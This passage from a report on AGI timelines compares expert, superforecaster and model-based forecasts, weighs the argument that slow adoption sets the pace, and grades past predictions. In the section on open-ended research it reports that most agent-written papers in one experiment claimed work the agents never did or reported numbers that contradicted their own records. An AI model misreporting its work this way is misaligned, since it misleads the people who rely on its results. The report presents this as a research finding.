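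For AGI, the difference could be several years. A panellist who expects the technology in 2040, and expects colleagues to need five years to accept it, should answer 2045. The panel's dates are more likely to be late than early, because checking a claim about every occupation in every sector takes a long time. Agreement could still come too early, since company leaders are already announcing AGI without a test. A footnote in the institute's summary describes the milestone as a commercial system outperforming "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which requires more skill than the main definition but covers less work.

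Another answer from the same survey suggests that experts expect more change by then than the 20% implies. LEAP asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which makes a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. That is well above their chance of a recognised AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may arise because the 35% is an average and the 20% is a median, and a few very high answers raise an average. Some experts may also think that AI can transform the world while still failing the test in a few occupations. The 35% is more relevant than the 20% to a planner who cares about disruption.

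Among the 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Forecasts from 2022 and 2023

Eight Samotsvety forecasters made their forecasts in January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT. Their milestone was an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to identify the machine and human contestants do their best to prove they are human. The AI had to compete with people in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. It would pass if at least half of the judges rated it more human than at least a third of the human contestants. The group recognised that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it became extremely capable and valuable, and told its forecasters to follow the spirit of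 the definition.

The published median of 2041 is the average of eight forecasters' medians. Six of these lay between 2034 and 2039, with a middle value of 2038 for the whole group, but the other two, 2050 and 2060, pulled the average up. On average, the forecasters gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Two forecasters named no year by which AGI would be 90% likely. They thought it might never arrive, mainly because some other catastrophe could come first. The group also thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if China and Taiwan avoided a conflict.

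In its previous public forecast, the group had given AGI only a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042. Some members still relied on general rules such as Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of success next year from the number of years people have tried and failed. But the group as a whole had moved towards thinking through AI progress year by year, and had spent more time using the latest systems.

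This is now weak evidence about the date. The forecasters had not seen GPT-4, let alone agents that do hours of research work, and skill at predicting next year's politics may not carry over to predicting a new technology decades ahead. A reply in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* makes the same objection to another set of superforecasts, from 2022, and adds that those forecasters had been badly wrong about computing power. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more than AI experts had.

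Forecasts from the big surveys of AI researchers have also gone out of date. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median answer to when machines will outperform humans at every task moved from 38 years away to 24. Such a large change in one year suggests that the respondents were reacting to the latest models and had no settled view of how AI develops.

LEAP is the closest thing to a 2026 successor to the 2023 survey, but its definition combines the task and occupation wordings that produced very different dates in that survey. LEAP requires a system to succeed in every occupation, which should push the date later, but only on 90% of the tasks in each, which should push it earlier. Its date of 2050 is close to the 2047 that researchers gave for the task wording in 2023, despite three years of very fast progress. The panels and questions differ too much to tell whether expectations changed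 between the two surveys.

### Why Erdil expects 2040

Erdil's forecast has been moving earlier for years. In 2023 it was about 2063 for the automation of nearly all remote jobs, and in April 2025 it was about 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil said "full" meant "literally everything" that people can do remotely, so the date depends on when the last few per cent of tasks, which may be the hardest, are automated.

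Erdil set out the reasons most fully in the April 2025 essay, which predates all of the 2026 evidence. The essay's three main arguments are about revenue, the computing power needed to run AI, and the limits of software research.

No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so Erdil used revenue instead. American jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in wages. The worldwide figure is roughly $20 trillion, allowing for countries where such jobs are rarer, and AI that did all of this work should bring in revenue on that scale. Erdil then looked at NVIDIA, whose chips most of the industry buys. If its revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

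Growth that fast rarely lasts, however. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation. Erdil thought it most plausible that AI's growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings would then take about 26 years instead of seven. Erdil still gave a 30% chance of full automation within ten years. One weakness of this method is that revenue depends on what customers have bought, so AI could be able to do the work long before revenue reflects it.

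The second argument starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers excel at things people find hard, such as arithmetic, and struggle with things people find easy, such as handling objects. Evolution had a very long time to make the brain efficient at the tasks people find easy. In Erdil's comparison, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research tasks that take many steps. As AI takes on the remaining work, its advantage in speed and cost should keep shrinking, until AI needs about as much computing power as the people it replaces.

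Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. All of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could together perform about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, equal to only four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, the total would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in 20 years, about ten times the capacity of all human brains combined. Erdil considers this a reasonable point for AI's work to become more economically important than human work.

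Erdil himself raised two of the good objections to this. A company can train a model once and run millions of copies, and it will use scarce chips to replace its most productive workers first. Erdil replied that AI already had these advantages in 2025, yet a top-end chip earned only about $10,000 a year, close to the world's economic output per person. He added that a chip's earnings had not risen since ChatGPT appeared. The estimate for the brain is also very uncertain, and if the true figure were ten times lower, the crossing point would come years sooner.

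The third argument, the one that still divides Erdil from forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo, is about a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI at a compounding rate without more chips or real-world data. Erdil doubted this in 2025 for three reasons. A researcher's job is messy, so automating it may be nearly as hard as automating remote work in general. Experiments need computing power and data, and extra thinking can't replace them indefinitely. Many important software improvements work only at large scale, so software progress may slow down when hardware progress does.

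Erdil called these arguments "not very strong" and put the chance of a software-only singularity at about 50% if they failed. Erdil's overall estimate was about 10% over a decade, for a tenfold acceleration lasting at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. Together these estimates imply roughly an 80% chance that the arguments hold, which is high for arguments Erdil considered weak.

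The 2026 evidence contradicts Erdil's prediction that algorithmic progress would not accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, and attributed mostly to AI, came while most of the economy still relied on human labour. The evidence is more consistent with Erdil's view that the acceleration will run into bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of 0.6 for the strength of the loop implies a speed-up that levels off.

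Erdil has accordingly raised the probability of a software-only singularity, from about 10% over ten years in the 2025 essay to 10–20% over the next three years in the November conversation recorded by Patel. But Erdil still thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence that the loop would run through many orders of magnitude of improvement before fizzling out.

The forecast with a median of 2040 puts a lot of probability on early dates. If full automation would soon follow an intelligence explosion, a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2040 leave about 30% for the twelve years from 2029 to 2040. That is 2.5% a year, compared with about 10% a year for an explosion in 2027 and 2028. Even with Erdil's lower figure of a 10% chance of an explosion before 2029, each of the next two years is riskier than a typical year in the 2030s. Erdil also does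 not expect progress to be slow in the meantime, and expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

The forum essay *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* combines an early date for AGI with a late one for superintelligence. In its scenario, AI that can do human-level work arrives between 2028 and 2032 but learns slowly, because it acquires new skills mainly when developers build the next model. Computing power grows more slowly after 2032. Wider industrial growth then makes the cycle of building models about a thousand times faster by around 2050. The essay treats this date as an upper bound because a faster-learning AI could appear at any time before then. If this is right, a planner could see AGI by 2030 and still have up to two decades before the most drastic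 changes.

### Ord's argument for a wide distribution

Toby Ord's forecast for transformative AI is very wide, with a median of 2038. He bases it less on a model of AI progress than on a view of how to respond when experts disagree. He puts the chance of its arrival within five years at about one in five.

Ord makes the argument in two steps in an essay for Forethought. First, well-informed people have disagreed about the date for years, and they draw on knowledge from different fields that no single person can judge. Anyone with a narrow forecast must assume that the others are very unlikely to have a better view. But when equally capable people disagree, the other person is right about half the time. Second, most of these experts are unsure themselves. Each of the leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

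Ord suggests that a reasonable choice for a planner is to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil, whose medians were up to 36 years apart, by averaging the probabilities they give to each year. The result is wider than a typical individual forecast because it includes both each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement among them.

The first step assumes that the people who disagree have the same evidence. Two equally good doctors who read the same scan and reach different conclusions should both become less confident, but if only one has seen the latest scan, the other's opinion should count for much less. Most of the late forecasts in the table were made without the latest evidence. LEAP's experts answered six months before METR published its report, and Samotsvety's forecasters almost four years before. Their forecasts don't show that either group would disagree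 with the report, and averaging those forecasts with November's would give old information too much weight.

Forecasters whom Ord cites have since moved to earlier dates, which also counts against using their old distributions. Patel had endorsed a broad curve with a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person. In November, Patel moved to 2030 at the latest for AI that matches the best experts in every field, and thought 2027 plausible. Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts was 2030 in early 2026, but by late November Kokotajlo thought the full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027. Erdil's dates also moved earlier, but by less. When nearly everyone who looks at new evidence moves in the same direction, people who haven't looked yet should expect to move that way too.

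Forecasts of AGI won't necessarily keep moving in the same direction. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later between 2023 and early 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes a senior employee of an AI company who came to expect AGI later after reasoning models appeared. The models became much better at mathematics and coding, but that skill didn't spread to everyday tasks such as booking a flight, which ruled out one route to sudden progress.

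Some people with access to the same public evidence also still disagree. Three weeks after the METR report, Erdil and Kokotajlo remained far apart on the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and neither could use the report to settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions. Ord's argument fully applies here, and a planner without special expertise has little reason to adopt either forecaster's number alone.

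The newer evidence also affects the early part of a forecast much more than the late part. If the loop at Anthropic compounds, AGI probably comes soon, but if it levels off, most of the old reasons for a late date remain. Suppose an early forecaster puts the chance that AGI comes after 2050 or never at 5%, while someone who agrees with LEAP's experts puts it at 60%. A planner who gives the first forecast nine times the weight of the second should still put the chance at 10.5%, so the planner's 80% interval would end just beyond 2050. The planner's median would be close to the early forecaster's.

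## The case that adoption sets the pace

A funder could know exactly when an AI company will automate its own research and still not know when journals, libraries or university departments will work differently. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, therefore considers the date of a laboratory milestone the wrong thing to plan around. In his July 2026 keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argued that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

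Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades, and they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan predict that capabilities will keep improving quickly while people and organisations change more slowly. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They want research on how to shorten that delay safely.

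### Four steps from a model to a changed institution

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) divides the path from invention to social effect into four steps, each with its own speed limit. The examples and measures below come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Step | Example | How to measure it | How long it may take, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
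| Capability | Large language models | Benchmarks | 10 to 20 years for a new idea, because of false starts; then major improvements every six months or so |
| Product | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much it helps users | Almost no time for a chatbot; longer where mistakes are costly |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Years, because users have to learn what it is good for and change their habits |
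| Change in organisations | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Up to decades, because rules, jobs and contracts have to change together |

The capability figures come from *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026). Brooks says that even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more to go from a solid product to mass use. That span covers the last two steps. Linux, the free operating system, dates from 1991, and every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Brooks picked these cases with hindsight and does not count the programs that spread in five years, so 20 years is better treated as a warning that adoption can be slow than as an average.

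Narayanan and Kapoor sum up the gap between the second step and the third as "deployment is not diffusion". Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. According to an older figure in Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The fourth step is the least predictable because one person can't take it alone. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

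### Reviewing a grant application

AI already has some of the capability a foundation would need to use it for reviewing grant applications. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents write papers on the research questions of two unpublished studies, then compared AI reviews of those papers with reviews by the researchers who ran the studies. The AI reviewers raised many of the experts' main criticisms, but they listed the fatal problems alongside many trivial ones, and the agents then treated them all as equally important. Both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether an AI reviewer recognises good work, which is most of what a funder needs. In the TASTE test of choosing between safety proposals, the newest models did no better than chance.

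Human reviewers are often inconsistent, however. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. AI might match that consistency before it has anything like an expert's judgement.

Next, somebody has to turn the model into a product that keeps unpublished ideas confidential and records what the model read. A software company could probably do this in months, but using the product also requires permission. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, largely because uploading an application breaches confidentiality. A more intelligent model would not remove that objection, though a secure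 private system might.

Someone also has to answer for errors. If a reviewer misreads an application, the applicant can complain, and the foundation can ask the reviewer for an explanation or stop inviting them. An AI developer is unlikely to accept that responsibility, so a named member of staff would have to sign each decision. If that person reads every application closely enough to sign honestly, much of the saved time disappears. The foundation could instead check a sample and tolerate some mistakes, but its board would have to make that decision, however well the AI scores on benchmarks.

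The largest gains would come from reorganising the whole process, for example by dropping annual deadlines and answering applicants within a week. Agreeing on and testing such changes would probably take several funding rounds. Applicants would also adapt. If AI lets each of them send five applications instead of one, the foundation is no better off. Narayanan and Kapoor say competition in scientific research is strong enough for productivity gains to feed such arms races.

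### Why economists expect single-digit growth

Economists reach a similar conclusion from the other direction, by asking what would have to happen for AI to transform national income. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in capabilities has already started. They still call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, against about 2% now. Standard growth theory allows much faster growth, but only if five things hold together:

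1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. Automated research makes technology itself advance explosively.

The second condition is the least obvious. Suppose AI does half of the economy's work for almost nothing, and people want the products of the two halves in fixed proportions. The displaced workers move to the other half, and total output doubles. The remaining human work limits output, however good AI becomes at its own half. A doubling over 15 years adds 4.7% a year to growth, so even on top of today's 2%, growth stays in single digits.

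Demand matters for the third condition as well. Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), objects that most studies estimate how much more AI will let firms produce, and few examine what people will want it for. Coyle notes that Anthropic's economic scenarios range from 2.4% to 15.4% annual growth, with 12% unemployment in the fastest. It is unclear who would buy that economy's output unless governments or shareholders passed on much of the income.

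Arguments like these have changed few minds. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) recounts a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and AI experts gave 25%. After each side had read the other's reasons, the superforecasters lowered their estimate to 2.5% and the experts kept theirs at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours on the disagreement, and their views did not converge either.

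Economic growth is a poor guide for research planning. Research and development makes up only around 3% of a rich country's economy, so AI could transform it completely in a decade of 4% growth.

### Whether present methods can reach AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep improving, so their argument doesn't depend on other sceptics' claim that today's methods will never produce AGI. In 2025 they wrote that people who came round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing had probably misunderstood it.

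The best-known evidence for the claim is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. In its March 2025 report, 76% of the 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

Since then, agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues have run hundreds of experiments over six days and fixed faults in rented computers without help, although 9 of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store with one avoidable human intervention. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as a sign of the explosion in capabilities. The agents in these experiments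 still run on large language models, the approach that most of the AAAI's respondents doubted.

None of this is AGI, so it doesn't refute the survey's respondents. But they had not seen agents work for days at a time, which makes the survey a poor basis for a plan in December 2026. "Current approaches" also has no fixed meaning, so someone who regards today's agents as a new approach can accept everything that has happened since the survey and still agree with the 2025 answer.

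The economist Daron Acemoglu suggests in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, that companies may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He thinks real intelligence is general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings, and that pursuing goals autonomously doesn't prove it, since insects do that too. This view fits models that do well on checkable tasks and badly on judgement, but it leaves open whether more training would close the gap.

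If AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, Brooks's 10 to 20 years would put a solid demonstration between about 2037 and 2047, the period many long-range plans already use. But those durations come from a time when people did all the research, and AI may shorten them.

### Two replies

People who expect AGI soon have a good answer to the adoption argument, which is that automating AI research requires hardly any adoption outside the laboratory. The company that trains the model also builds the tools, employs the users and decides what they may delegate, so it can go through all four steps without waiting for a hospital or a funder. Anthropic, which already delegates a growing share of this work to AI, warns that full self-improvement, while not inevitable, could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and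 Kapoor's original essay barely mentioned this possibility.

They answered in the guide that the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so improving its design can't remove them. That is convincing for the foundation's grant reviews, where the obstacles are confidentiality, responsibility and the behaviour of applicants, but less so for AI research, where METR measured a doubled pace with no help from the wider economy. A much more capable AI could also avoid some of the slower steps. If it can do a whole job, nobody has to learn to use it, and a new organisation designed around it can replace an old one that refuses to change. A new funder could do this within a few years, though a new drug regulator could not.

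Software also spreads faster than it used to. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these were curious early adopters, and that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. They allow that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Their usage figures are from 2025 or earlier, though, and programming has since changed so much that many developers wouldn't work without AI, even for METR's follow-up trial.

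Programmers can test AI's work immediately and rarely need anyone's permission to use it. The same is true of data analysis and literature searches, so researchers may hand these tasks to AI within a few years of the capability appearing. AI's work on grant decisions and clinical trials takes longer to test and more often needs approval, so a research plan that assumes one adoption speed for all of these tasks will be wrong about most of them.

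### What each side would need to see

Narayanan and his co-authors have conceded a good deal on AI automating AI research. In September 2025 the guide said the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but acknowledged in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. By May 2026, in the abstract for a seminar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Narayanan was calling the automation of most cognitive labour "worth taking seriously". In an interview excerpted by Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he went further and said that AI will do any task people can specify precisely, while humans would keep the work that nobody can specify, such as figuring out what to do next. The July keynote defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, with self-improvement as the main example. The November essay announces a research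 organisation, STABL, that will look for early signs of such a discontinuity.

They still see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. Three 2026 experiments support them:

- Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent six days and $3,000 of model use. Both papers earned clear rejections from the original authors, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and spent less than half of the money.
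- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.
- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 follow-up papers on problems set by scientists at US national laboratories. None met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, mostly because they claimed work the agent never did or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

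The first two tests cover only two papers and one technique, and the graders in the first knew that an AI had written what they were reading. More seriously, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it consists of improving measurable quantities, agents could advance it a long way while still failing all of these tests. METR's results suggest that agents have already advanced it somewhat.

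Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models. If the original authors begin to accept the agents' papers, the chasm is closing and a discontinuity becomes much more likely. If they keep rejecting the papers and the pace that METR measured levels off, forecasters who expect AGI early should move their dates later.

Neither result would reveal much about adoption, because that evidence has to come from outside the laboratories. Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, but they could win even if AI had transformed research by 2030. A better test for a research funder is whether institutions like it start letting AI make decisions that no named person has to sign.

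## How accurate past forecasts were and how likely AGI is by 2040

Nobody can grade a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes. But many of the same forecasters also made predictions about 2025 and 2026, and enough of those predictions can now be checked to assess their accuracy. When they were wrong, the forecasters mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

### Who was too slow

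Todd compared the predictions of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders, as well as Todd's own, with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

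| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average panellist | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
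| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open maths problem of Millennium Prize standing | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were too low even though critics had accused Todd of believing company hype. One reason was that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether it would stay fast, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The other reason was that Todd misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score doubles from 2% to 4%, it is easy to expect 6% next, but another doubling would take it to 8%.

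Forecasters did not underestimate the pace of change in every area. Most correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Todd's claim that "almost everyone" underestimated progress is also slightly too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated AI's score on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and overestimated it on a software engineering test (88% forecast, 81% actual). They were furthest off on revenue,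 expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised $16 billion by the end of the year, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Company leaders' forecasts look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, and only one had come true. The four misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five famous predictions are a tiny and unrepresentative sample. The ledger also counts a prediction as a miss if it comes true a few months late, whereas Todd's rule would treat that as a fairly good forecast. A planner can use Todd's rule for near-term announcements, but the rule has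 no track record for dates ten years away.

### Two forecasts by the LEAP panel

Events very quickly overtook two forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey. The first was about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The institute asked what it would be at the end of the year, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

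On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December, and more than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected over eight months had happened in 18 days. The superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

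The other forecast, about mathematics, comes from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was 60% by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), but according to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

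It took a little over a year. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, two months after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

The panel's timing was poor, although giving 60% to something that then happens is not an obvious error. If the chance was the same in every year up to the end of 2040, a total of 60% means about 6% a year, or about 7% by November 2026. Most panellists probably had an even lower number in mind for the first year, since they would have expected AI to improve over the period. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel on other questions, gave 7% by December 2027. One surprise at 7% could be bad luck, but several in a row in the same direction suggest that the panel expects too little of AI.

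### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress in its first year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its predictions for 2025 with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measurable prediction, they calculated a pace of progress, where 100% means progress matched the scenario and 50% means a change expected to take six months took a year. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the predictions they couldn't quantify were on schedule.

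They got the 65% by grouping similar predictions before averaging. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, though they think this is a worse measure. With more data, they raised the main figure to about 75% in July, and by August they were giving a range of 70–90%.

The individual results varied a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation didn't reach the level forecast for June until October 2025. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the forecast 85%. AI's speed-up of AI research was also behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how useful AI was in early 2025.

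That last item matters most for the date of AGI, and it looked very different nine months later. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Their August model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is uncertain, and the model did better than this if the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range. Otherwise, the forecasters best known for early dates underestimated the speed-up, on which those dates mostly depend.

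Their dates had also been getting earlier all year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's median went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. Forecasters who react fully to each piece of news should be about as likely to move their next forecast later as earlier. Repeated moves in one direction are a sign of reacting too little, but three updates in a year when AI did speed up are not strong evidence of it.

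### Why benchmark misses are weak evidence about AGI

Forecasters who underestimated AI in 2025 have not necessarily set their AGI dates too late. The survey of 421 people is the best available test of this because it asked for both kinds of forecast. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did. Respondents with later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

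People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates for AGI differ mainly because they disagree about how much benchmark progress tells us about progress towards AGI. If Erdil is right that the last few per cent of remote work is the hardest part, AI could get full marks on every existing test years before it could do everyone's job. A wrong forecast about FrontierMath would do little to weaken that argument.

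Most of the questions that forecasters got wrong were about tasks a computer can grade, where AI has improved fastest. Most forecasters were right to expect little change in economic output and employment, which depend on whole occupations and institutions. Revenue is an exception to this pattern, since it measures what customers will pay for and even the optimists underestimated it.

The misses should still change a late AGI forecast to the extent that it depended on slow progress at checkable tasks. An AI researcher who expected AGI in 2060 partly because they expected AI to need until 2054 to solve a great mathematical problem has lost one of the reasons for that date. Erdil has much less reason to revise, having expected rapid progress on benchmarks all along.

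### How reliable the methods are

Sarma and colleagues concluded in their review that all the main ways of forecasting AGI are immature. Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived yet, and accuracy on precise, short-term questions may not carry over to a vague question about something decades away. AI researchers have little practice at forecasting, while superforecasters lack expertise in AI. There is no evidence on which kind of expertise should count for more.

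Older AI forecasts have a discouraging record. The review cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which found experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". People tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked. The sample was limited, but the pattern may have continued. The median forecast was 24 years away in the 2023 survey and again among the LEAP experts in 2026. Forecasts that stay the same distance away may reflect what feels like a reasonable answer more than any view of how AI develops.

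Models based on computing power make their assumptions explicit, but their forecasts depend heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. Estimates of the brain's computing power, for example, differ by factors of many thousands, and a modest change to such an estimate can move the forecast date of AGI by decades. A single person or team usually builds each model, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or check the code for errors.

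Benchmarks have their own problems, because models reach the top of a new test within a year or two and some have seen the questions in training. OpenAI also paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who wrote the questions didn't know about this arrangement. This was a good reason to distrust high scores in early 2025, but it is a weaker reason now that AI is solving problems that nobody had solved.

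The review rates several common signals by how consistent and independent they are, not by how well they predict a date. It gives a "high" rating to growth in computing power, the amount companies invest, and the shift of forecasts towards earlier years. The continuation of scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more compute and data) gets "medium", and specific dates for AGI and forecasts of economic effects get "low".

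The "high" rating for earlier forecasts seems generous. The median on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and surveys and models moved the same way. But Metaculus users read the surveys, survey respondents read about the models, and all of them use the same chatbots. The review warns that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them all to make the same mistake. It also notes that forecasts can change the outcome, for example when a forecast of early AGI attracts investment that makes AGI arrive even sooner.

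Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planners to treat AGI dates as scenarios to prepare for, and to decide in advance which developments would change their plans. Their examples include an AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They don't endorse any probability, which is reasonable for a review of methods, but a foundation deciding whether to fund a ten-year project has to assume one, at least implicitly.

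### The probability of AGI by 2040

The table below gives each main forecast's probability that its milestone will arrive by the end of 2040. Only Erdil's 50% comes directly from a published median, and the other six are estimates.

| Forecast | Made in | Event | Chance by the end of 2040 |
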